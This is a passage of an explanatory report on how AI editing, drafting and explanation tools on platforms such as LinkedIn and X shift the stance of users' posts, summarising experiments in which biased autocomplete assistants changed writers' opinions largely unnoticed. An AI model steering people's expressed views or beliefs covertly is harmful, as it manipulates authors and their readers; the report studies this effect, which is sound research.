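# How AI writing and explanation tools on social networks can steer public opinion, and why they are harder to regulate than targeted political advertising

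## What the AI tools on social networks do

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system writes, changes or explains the messages. On social networks it mostly takes the form of small features around the post, such as a button that polishes a text before the user publishes it, or one that explains a stranger's remark. These features run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. The opinion expressed in a message starts out as a person's own. Researchers have become interested in these tools because they can somewhat change the position a text expresses, and can do so in the same direction for a great many users.

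The central study of the subject is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany and the Oxford Internet Institute. It begins with an invented user who leans towards using AI in schools and writes, "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The user presses a button marked "Improve my post" and gets back "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning", followed by a promise to "revolutionize education for every student". The new version takes the same side, but it drops "might" and turns a mild endorsement into a call to join in. The user finds it more engaging and publishes it.

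That is an editing tool, which rewrites a post the user has already written. A drafting tool writes the whole post from an idea the user types in, which may be as brief as "software could adapt lessons to each pupil". The author then has no earlier version to compare with the result, and the tool has to fill in whatever the idea left open, including how firmly the author believes it.

Contextualising tools give the reader an explanation or summary of a post without changing the post itself. A reader who asked for an explanation of the education post might get three short points about successful trials of tutoring software, or three about pupils who let a chatbot do their homework. Either set could be accurate, but each would give the reader a different idea of how well founded the post is. Summaries also often replace the original, as someone who reads the summary of a video may never watch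 it.

All these cases involve a change in a text's stance, which is the position it takes on an issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues score stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), with software that compares each text with others already labelled as for or against. One of their examples is a real, sarcastic tweet about ice cracking in summer, with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". It scored 0.207 on acknowledging climate change. A small language model, asked to improve it, produced a post about new research on thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag "#ClimateAction" and a score of 0.974. The model had either missed the sarcasm or removed it. A reversal like this is easier to notice than the change to the education post. An author would probably notice and reject it, so the researchers leave such cases out of their main analysis.

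### How such a tool works

When a user presses the tool's button, the platform sends a language model the text of the post and the task that the button stands for. It usually also sends a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that users normally do not see. The model returns a new text, which the user of a drafting or editing tool can then accept, change or discard.

An AI editing tool can require little more than short instructions to a language model. Tsirtsis and colleagues wrote their own to imitate LinkedIn's editing feature in their experiments. They instructed the model in a system prompt to make posts "clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning" and to stay within two or three sentences. They then added a one-line request, either "Improve the following post" or a variant that asked for a more engaging or more polished version.

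The actual instructions for "Explain this post", the X feature that adds context to posts, are public. In its template, X instructs its model, Grok, to explain a given post and follow four guidelines. Grok should include only context that is directly relevant and also surprising, informative, educational or entertaining. It should not state the obvious. It should offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). It should also draw on scientific studies and other evidence. The template includes formatting rules too, and the reader gets three short bullet points.

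LinkedIn's software assessed a user's request and passed it to one of several specialised models, including one for "takeaways for posts" (Tech Brew, 2024). It could also draw on the profiles of a recruiter and a job seeker to fill out a draft message between them, so the model may use material that the user never typed.

Stance can change at several points along this chain, starting with the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies lean in largely similar directions, and they suggest that overlapping training data from the internet may be the reason. The platform's instructions can also change the stance, and a single sentence in a template applies to every post the feature handles. The researchers traced a pro-life lean in Grok's explanations of abortion posts to one of X's four guidelines. The wording of the task may matter too. A request for a "more engaging"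 post doesn't mention stance, but on a contested issue firmer text is often livelier, and a cautious "might" is easy to cut. When contextualising tools search for material, the explanation also depends on which studies and posts they find.

The tools also differ in who decides what to do with the output. An author who edits a post with AI can check the result against the original, though this check is only as good as the author's attention. With "Explain this post", the explanation goes straight to the reader who asked for it, and the post's author has no chance to approve it.

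Language models can also return a different version of the same post each time someone presses the button. If a tool strengthened some posts and softened others at random, the changes would largely cancel out over many users. The concern is directional bias, an average change of stance towards the same side of an issue across many texts.

### Where people meet these tools

LinkedIn has the longest public history with these tools. In July 2023 it was testing a drafting tool inside the box where members write posts. According to *LinkedIn Rolls Out Generative AI Tools to Write Posts* (2023), members explained what they wanted to say, in a recommended minimum of 30 words, and received a draft to review, edit and publish. LinkedIn later added a feature for editing finished posts, which stayed in use for more than two years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) noted in early July 2026,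 in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, that this feature was offered to paying members.

Within weeks that description was out of date. LinkedIn had been criticised for the amount of "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated text and images) in its feeds. It had already announced a plan to reduce generic AI-written posts, though TechRadar reported that it still called AI a helpful tool for refining language. On 30 July 2026 its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, went further, announcing that members would be able to flag suspected slop and that the company would drop its "enhance your post" tool (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The change covered private messages as well as posts, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, which also noted that LinkedIn had once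 promoted a "rewrite with AI" button on every post.

LinkedIn removed the enhancer in August. Its replacement, Post Proofreader, reached Premium members in September, and Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, judged it a "somewhat similar" tool under a new name. Unlike the enhancer, the proofreader marks its suggestions as tracked changes, so an author can see when it would change the stance of a post by deleting a word like "might", and can keep the word. LinkedIn also promises that the tool will not change a member's voice. That promise deserves some caution, because the models in the experiments of Tsirtsis and colleagues shifted the stance of posts despite instructions to preserve voice and meaning. LinkedIn has shown no sign of bringing the enhancer back. The additions to its post box that Hutchinson (2026) described in December, in *LinkedIn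 teases new posting features*, are text formatting and a preview.

LinkedIn has also built AI tools for readers. TechTarget described "AI-powered insights" on posts in Premium members' feeds, with suggested questions that open a chatbot conversation about the post's topic.

On X, the explanation tool became prominent first. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, which makes Grok, announced on 30 November 2024 that a Grok button was "very slowly rolling out". He advised users to "press this button when you are confused by a post" or want more context (Convergence India). xAI formally announced the button two weeks later (The Express Tribune, *xAI unveils faster Grok model*, 2024), at about the time it made Grok free to all X users (ETCentric, *Grok-2 Chatbot Is Now Available Free to All Users of X Social*). In the current version of their study, Tsirtsis and colleagues treat "Explain this post" as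 a live feature. X has since gone beyond single posts with bots that search posts across the platform and answer questions about trends, a service mainly for marketers (Hutchinson, *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, October 2026).

YouTube uses a language model to write video summaries from transcripts. It was describing its AI features publicly by 2024, and Tsirtsis and colleagues count the summaries among the main examples of AI-mediated communication. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, devoted its July 2026 AI announcements to images and video. Its new Muse Image and Muse Video generate media rather than rework users' text. Snapchat distinguished between AI-generated and AI-edited videos that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it would stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight section but would exempt and label videos that users had edited with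 Snapchat's own AI tools.

### How many people use them

Nobody outside the companies knows precisely how often people use these tools. LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion registered accounts, but only some of them had access to the enhancer. The most direct statement about its use came from Ryan Roslansky, then LinkedIn's chief executive, who said in June 2025 that few members used it but gave no number. Shibu (2025) attributed the low use to members not wanting to sound like an AI. There are no public figures for how often people press the button on X or read a summary on YouTube.

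Pangram, which makes AI-text detection software, flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated in a July 2026 study. For comparison, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 web pages from the same month, in which 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, up from about 2% five years before. The million clicks in the title came within two weeks of the button's launch, but they reflect readers' suspicions, which may be wrong.

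Roslansky's remark and Pangram's figure are a year apart but could both be right. Members can write a post with a chatbot elsewhere and paste it in, and automated accounts add more AI text. If much of the AI text on LinkedIn comes from these sources, ending the enhancer changed little, and the instructions that shape the text belong to another company. Pangram's percentages also cover only posts that look machine-written from start to finish. They exclude the posts that matter most here, in which a person had something to say and a tool adjusted how they said it.

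### Other ways to influence opinion

AI-mediated communication is easily confused with other kinds of influence, such as persuasion by a chatbot. When a chatbot argues for a position, it addresses the user directly, and the user can at least tell that the messages are meant to persuade. An editing tool doesn't argue for a position, and other people read its words under the user's name.

Automated accounts that pose as people serve an operator's purpose. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used the AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. She finds it still unclear whether such foreign campaigns move public opinion.

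Feed ranking decides which posts people see and leaves the wording alone. LinkedIn uses it against slop, by showing flagged posts to fewer people.

Targeted political advertising, the usual point of comparison for lawmakers, consists of paid political messages that a platform shows to people selected using their personal data. It is also called microtargeting when the selected groups are small. Every such advertisement has a sponsor, the person or organization on whose behalf it is made or shown.

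## Measurements of how AI editing changes the position of a text

Researchers can measure how an editing tool affects stance by giving a language model texts whose stance they already know, asking it to edit them, and scoring the stance of the edited versions. Because they don't need to recruit writers or readers, they can test thousands of texts on many models. This method measures only the edits a tool offers its users, who may reject or correct them.

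### Rewriting posts on 13 topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues used two existing collections of texts labeled by stance. One contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single-sentence arguments from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They had the models improve the Twitter posts, as an editing tool would, and turn the web arguments into new posts, which is closer to drafting.

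For each Twitter topic, the researchers sampled up to 200 posts from each side of the debate. They sent every post to each model with three differently worded requests and collected five answers to each request, because a model's answers vary. A topic with 400 posts therefore produced about 6,000 rewrites per model. The system prompt always instructed the model to keep the user's voice and meaning.

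The main analysis covers four fairly small models that anyone can download: Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, Ministral from Mistral AI and Qwen from Alibaba. The appendices add larger versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, as well as two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, for a total of nine. The models occasionally refused to edit hateful posts. The researchers dropped these refusals, which made up about 9% of the Twitter rewrites for gpt-oss-20b and under 2% for every other model.

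### How the researchers scored stance

The scoring uses embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, the researchers averaged the lists of all the texts labelled "in favour" and, separately, the lists of all those labelled "against". A new text scores close to 1 if its list is much nearer to the "in favour" average and close to 0 if it is much nearer to the "against" average. Five classifiers, each with a different embedding model, score every text this way. The final score is an average of the five that gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

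The bias of a single edit is the new score minus the old one, or β = y − x. For example, one Twitter user wrote sarcastically that wanting to improve the world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly", and added the hashtag "#feminist". The post scored 0.704 on feminism. Llama rewrote it as a post by someone "proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive", which scored 0.965. The bias of this edit is 0.965 − 0.704 = 0.261, towards feminism.

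One such edit reveals little about whether a tool favours one side, because the tool could be making everybody's posts more emphatic. Suppose it moved a supporter's post from 0.70 to 0.80 and an opponent's from 0.30 to 0.20. Both posts would be more extreme, but the average change would be zero. If the opponent's post rose to 0.40 instead, the average change would be +0.10. The researchers estimated this average for every topic and model with a regression that accounts for repeated texts and requests.

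### Which way the texts moved

Gemma-3-12B, the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues examine most closely, moved the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". On all six topics, the researchers could rule out an average shift of zero with 95% probability. The small Llama and Ministral models behaved much like Gemma, but the small Qwen model showed little average bias on any Twitter topic except feminism, where its bias was moderate.

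The main analysis excludes rewrites that reversed the text's position, but the appendices report how many there were. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the percentage of "in favour" texts that became "against", and the second is the percentage of "against" texts that became "in favour".

| Topic | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 / 60.8 | 1.3 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 18.8 |
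| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 / 56.7 | 3.3 / 21.5 | 0.6 / 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 / 31.6 | 2.0 / 18.0 | 0.6 / 20.8 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5 / 27.3 | 1.1 / 11.1 | 1.6 / 10.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 / 11.7 | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.5 / 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 / 7.7 | 4.1 / 5.0 | 2.7 / 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 / 0.3 | 17.0 / 1.0 | 11.2 / 1.6 |

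On most topics, the two figures in each cell are far apart. If the models had only made random mistakes, the figures would be similar, as they are for Donald Trump. Gemma turned about 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored as feminist, and fewer than one in 200 went the other way. Even Qwen, which had a small average bias, switched posts mostly in one direction. GPT-5.6 Luna switched posts less often than Gemma on every topic here, but its switches on gun control and the death penalty also went mostly in one direction.

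Using a larger model does not reliably reduce these changes either. Between the smaller and larger models, the share of posts against feminism that changed sides fell from 52% to 42% for Llama and from 61% to 51% for Gemma, but rose from 30% to 36% for Qwen.

Several of these shifts, including those on feminism, gun control and the death penalty, match liberal positions in American politics. Gemma's shifts in favour of both Clinton and Trump, and against atheism, don't fit so well. A preference for warm, upbeat wording might explain these cases better than a political leaning would, because a friendlier post about Trump counts as favouring him and a more grateful post about faith counts as opposing atheism.

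### How reliable the scores are

On texts written by people, the combined classifiers put about 90% of the web arguments and 87% of the Twitter posts on the correct side. Accuracy was lowest for feminism, at 82%, which also showed the largest shifts. These figures may be slightly too high, because the same texts were used to compute the averages that define the two sides. In a stricter check on abortion, the researchers scored the texts of one collection with averages from the other, and accuracy stayed between 83% and 84%.

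The classifier's scores are harder to trust for the AI rewrites, because their style differs from that of the human texts. One Twitter user joked that people kept asking "if I'm going to be a vicar", and the post scored 0.231 on atheism. The larger Gemma added a request to "send prayers", and the score fell to 0.061, although neither version mentioned atheism and the rewrite had only added religious vocabulary. Other changes are unmistakable, as when the small Llama rewrote a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" as one with the hashtag "#ProChoice". Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that future studies involve human participants to guard against classifier errors, and such a check would show how many of the shifts are changes of position and how many are only changes of vocabulary.

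The score also reflects the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, not how strongly its author feels. Removing irony from a feminist post can raise its score by making it easier to classify. But greater clarity alone should raise the scores of supporters' posts and lower those of opponents' posts, so it can't easily explain an average shift to one side.

To test whether the scores respond to changes of stance, the researchers added a sentence to Gemma's system prompt, such as "You strongly support conservative views" or the liberal equivalent. As expected, the bias rose for Clinton and fell for Trump as the added sentence became more liberal, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as it became more conservative. This is good evidence that the scores follow stance, but weaker evidence that a score of zero means a neutral text, since a classifier that scores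 all polished prose as slightly favourable would pass the same test.

The main results are more conservative because they leave out rewrites that switch sides, which are the largest changes. On feminism, this excludes most of Gemma's rewrites of opposing posts. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with these rewrites included.

The regression's intercept is taken to represent the average bias, but its meaning depends on how the researchers coded the variable for a post's original stance. Suppose that a tool pulls all posts towards the middle, so that those in favour fall by 0.10, those against rise by 0.10, and the average change is zero. If the variable is −½ for "against" and +½ for "in favour", the intercept is also zero. If the variable is 0 for "against" and 1 for "in favour", the intercept is the average change among opposing posts alone, which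 is +0.10, and the pull to the middle would look like a push in favour.

Tsirtsis and colleagues say only that the variable is binary, but they describe the intercept as an average over all pairs of texts, which fits a coding of −½ and +½. A pull to the middle is hard to reconcile with the results under either coding. With zeros and ones, such a pull would give every topic the same sign, but atheism has the opposite sign to the rest. The side switches in the table, which don't depend on the regression, are also lopsided. A push to one side therefore explains the results better, although the exact size of the averages would depend on the coding.

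### Essays instead of posts

A post of two or three sentences gives a model little text to edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) looks at longer texts, beginning with 86 student essays for or against self-driving cars. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and each has a first draft and a revision the student made after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so that they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

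The researchers asked the models for five kinds of revision, including general improvements, minimal edits and grammar corrections only. They again used embeddings to compare meanings, this time measuring how far and in which direction each essay moved. The students' own revisions moved their essays a little, in many different directions. The models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. Requests to complete or expand an essay had the largest effect, but even requests to correct only the grammar caused a considerable shift.

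One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, even though this no longer followed, and removed the "perhaps". It also added that the cars should wait "until we can implement them efficiently". A reader of the new version would think the student supported self-driving cars but worried about the timing.

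The models also changed the wording a great deal. The researchers compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no words in common). Most of the students' own revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted meaning the least of the three models, averaged 0.476 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56%, which removed much of the first-person voice.

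These comparisons are weaker evidence about stance than about meaning and style. Embeddings also register tone and vocabulary, so a shift in a common direction could partly reflect a common style. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude from reading examples that the essays drifted towards support for self-driving cars, but they don't report how many essays changed their conclusion. The instructions were also somewhat contradictory, because some requests for grammar edits came with expert comments that could call for changes of content. That probably doesn't explain the shift, because the models changed the essays more when they worked without the comments.

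The same researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use as they liked, while the other 45 wrote without it. Of those 55, 28 used the model sparingly or not at all, and 27 let it write much of the essay. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral.

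The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays were neutral without AI, about 51 in 100 would be neutral among heavy users. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied with them as the group without AI.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write their essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The result shows that heavy use was correlated with neutral essays, but only suggests that heavy use caused the neutrality.

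### When the user supplies only a topic

Many people who ask a model to write about an issue don't state a view. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) studied such requests on a much larger scale. They took 212 political issues and 3,916 ways of asking for a text, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They phrased each issue in three ways (neutrally, as something good and as something bad), which gives nearly 2.5 million possible requests. They ran 636,000 of these on each of ten models from 2024 and 2025, and used one of the ten, the larger Llama, to rate every answer on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a neutral midpoint.

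On more than 70% of the issues, each model took one position in at least half of its answers, even when the request was neutral. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. Its usual answer was for or against on 111 of these and neutral or ambivalent on the other 69. Some of this consistency is desirable, as few people would want a balanced essay on domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which Americans disagree about, while it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

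The researchers could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using votes from the website iSideWith. On 17 of these issues, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The website's users choose to take part, and 20 issues are a small sample of American politics, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the models' party leaning.

The requests that did take a side are the closest to editing. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to present an issue as good, it usually complied on 167 of the 212 issues, but on 77 of those it typically added something on the opposing side. When they asked it to present an issue as bad, the corresponding counts were 197 and 86. The more one-sided a model was by default, the harder it was to get it to write the opposite. A user who agrees with the model's default position is therefore more likely to get the text they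 asked for than one who disagrees.

### Why some studies find a push to one side and others find neutrality

The results on posts and on the happiness essays seem to conflict, because the models strengthened a particular side in the posts, while heavy use was associated with taking no side in the essays. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. "It depends" is a much more natural answer to whether money leads to happiness than it is in a post about Hillary Clinton. The results of Röttger and colleagues support this explanation. They tested GPT-4o-mini, the model that the happiness essayists used, with the same 1,000 ways of asking for a text on each issue, and it was neutral on some issues and one-sided on others.

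The task also matters. A request for an essay may give the model no opinion to preserve, so the model must take a position or avoid one, whereas an editing tool receives a text that already has a position. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the heavy users' essays tended towards neutrality, while the edited student essays shifted towards approval of self-driving cars. The two sets of essays were on different topics, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the topic.

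Length may also be a factor. An essay has room for a paragraph of counterarguments, and the hedging in *IssueBench* was often a small concession to the other side. In a rewritten post of two or three sentences, a concession would take up much of the text. None of the three studies varied length alone, so nobody has yet measured its effect.

The measures also differ in whether they can label a text as neutral. The judges in the studies of essays and of *IssueBench* could do so, but the classifiers for the posts only have averages for "in favour" and "against", so a neutral rewrite still receives a score on one side or the other. Some of the posts that seemed to change sides may therefore have only become neutral. When Tsirtsis and colleagues studied Grok's explanations, so many of the statements were neutral that the classifiers were unsuitable, and the researchers switched to a method with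 a neutral category.

Together, the studies support the general finding that models pull texts towards a default position of their own, which is neutral on some issues and partisan on others. The further an author's views are from that position, the more their text would change. To test this directly, researchers could ask one model for both a short and a long version of the same posts, and score all the results on a scale with a neutral point.

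### Possible causes

A model's editing bias might reflect the opinions it states when asked directly. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored the statements in the same way as the posts. The models' statements and their editing bias had a moderate positive correlation. On atheism, however, the models made favourable statements but moved users' posts against it. Testing the opinions a model states is therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

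The correlation might also be only moderate because a model's stated opinion is unstable. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models how far they agreed with policy statements, then reworded the statements without changing their meaning, for instance by putting them in the passive. The rewording shifted the answers by roughly half a point to over a point on a seven-point scale. One of the four was Gemma-3-12B, the main model in the experiment on posts. Asking a model for its opinion once therefore gives a rough measure of what it tends to favour.

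It is well established that models from different companies lean the same way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues tentatively attribute this to overlapping training data. Röttger and colleagues compared how often each pair of models took each position, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and even the least similar pair stayed below 0.03. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical of China than the others. Where a company is based seems to make some difference, whether through its choice of data or later training.

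Similar results don't prove that the data are responsible, because companies also use similar methods to tune their models after the initial training. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier experiments on both stages. In one, changing only the mix of training texts altered a model's political leaning. In another, models trained to be truthful leaned left, although nobody had trained them on politics. *IssueBench* measures finished models, so it cannot separate the two influences.

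Abdulhai and colleagues favour an explanation based on how models are trained. Companies commonly train models to produce answers that people rate highly, which does little to reward preserving what a particular author meant. A model trained this way might learn to write whatever most people find convincing, which the researchers compare to clickbait. They found that the models' revisions contained more emotional and more analytical language. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, since they did not compare the same model before and after training on ratings.

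These studies of writing tools deliberately changed only one cause of bias, the instruction given to the model. Adding one sentence about political views shifted Gemma's bias, and reversed it on abortion, with no change to the data or the training. The company that runs a tool can therefore change the direction of its bias, even if it had no part in building the model.

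## Experiments on people who write with a biased assistant

A writing tool can make a post firmer than its author intended without changing the author's opinion. To test whether opinions change too, researchers have given people deliberately biased writing assistants and asked for their views afterwards.

The assistants in the main experiments use autocomplete. When the writer pauses, a suggested continuation appears after the last word, and the writer can press a key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. These assistants are more like drafting tools than like a button that edits a finished post, because the suggestions appear while the writer is still deciding what to say.

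### The 2023 experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to join a discussion on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. They chose the topic because it matters politically but is not so controversial that most people have entrenched views. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) presented this as the first study to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinions.

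The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of about 500. One group wrote without help, one received suggestions in favour of social media, and one received suggestions against it. GPT-3 generated the suggestions. To bias them, the software added a hidden instruction before the participant's text to explain why social media is good (or bad). In early tests, the model's suggestions tended to match the view of participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Human raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model then suggested took the intended side.

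Another 500 people labelled the sentences in the finished posts. Participants without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Compared with this group, participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Haste explains only part of this difference. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), the assistant shifted posts by an average of 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Most participants also did much of their own writing. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions at all.

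The participants' opinions moved less than their posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Psychologists usually call a value of 0.2 small.

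Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not measure how each person's opinion changed. They asked participants afterwards to recall their earlier views, but the assistant had affected these recollections too. Also, the group without an assistant saw no arguments, so people who used one may have changed their minds simply because they read some, as they might after reading a leaflet.

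### The 2026 experiments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) addressed both gaps with two experiments on 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on the 2023 study.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second used an assistant running on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing and then wrote without autocomplete. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey that included questions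 on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

On a five-point scale, participants who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved one step, such as from "not sure" to mild agreement. It is hard to say whether this effect is larger than the one in 2023, because Cohen's d (the shift divided by the standard deviation) depends on how widely the answers varied. If the standard deviation was 1.25 points, a half-point shift would give a d of 0.4.

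The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so reading the arguments can't fully explain the assistant's influence. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing either. Participants read the list once, before they began writing, whereas the autocomplete repeatedly suggested points that fitted the sentence they were working on. Some of the assistant's extra influence may have come from more frequent and better-timed exposure to the arguments.

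About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to refuse, so they were not a random sample. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused probably supported testing less to begin with, so comparing them with the unaided group would understate how far their opinions moved.

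In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

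People with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while those without it did not. This is stronger evidence than a difference between groups measured only at the end. The result also suggests that the effect is not limited to topics like social media, on which many people have no firm view.

### Noticing the bias and being warned about it

Few participants noticed that the assistants were one-sided. In 2023, only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The question is a rough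 test of awareness, because someone can recognise that an argument is one-sided and still find it reasonable.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in opinion, which suggests that people weren't influenced only because they didn't notice the bias. The researchers had expected the warning to work because similar messages have helped people resist misinformation.

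Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had found a similar effect with chatbots in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 299 Americans discuss obscure political topics and a city budget with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side, often even when it opposed their own party's, and those who recognised the bias moved no less. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. However, the study didn't randomly assign people to recognise the bias or to know more about AI, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that affected how easily they were persuaded.

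Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot discussed economic misconceptions with people who held them. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points (28% less) after a strong message about the chatbot's political bias and by 0.93 points (23% less) after a lighter one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified images of tissue samples with help from a faulty AI, and a warning about errors made them less likely to pick up its bias.

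One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's reply and a diagnostic recommendation remain separate from the user's own judgement. Users can give such advice less weight, and with the tissue samples they can also look at the image again. An argument suggested for an essay is harder to set aside because it soon becomes part of what the writer is saying. Even for the chatbot, more than 70% of the persuasive effect remained despite the stronger message.

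Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need an intervention at the moment they see the suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a display that showed writers, as they typed, how similar their text was to the AI's. Writers used it to monitor how much they were reusing and to decide when to paraphrase. The display might reduce copying, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the AI from changing writers' opinions, because a writer who paraphrases the AI's argument is still making that argument.

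### Why writing with an assistant might change an opinion

Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations, all older than AI. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who write something they don't believe feel uncomfortable, and they relieve the discomfort by changing their belief. According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure what they think infer it from what they have written. The third explanation, biased scanning, is that arguments for one side come to mind more easily after a person has worked with them.

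Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether people feel they should follow the assistant's suggestions, as they might defer to an expert or try to please a co-author. Of the participants who shared the assistant's opinion, 84% said it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who didn't share it said the assistant was not knowledgeable. But participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it, and the researchers concluded that this kind of influence was probably limited.

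Research outside AI provides good evidence that writing an argument can change the writer's opinion. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They asked students to write in favour of an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees, and reminded some of them that they could refuse. Other students wrote about unrelated policies.

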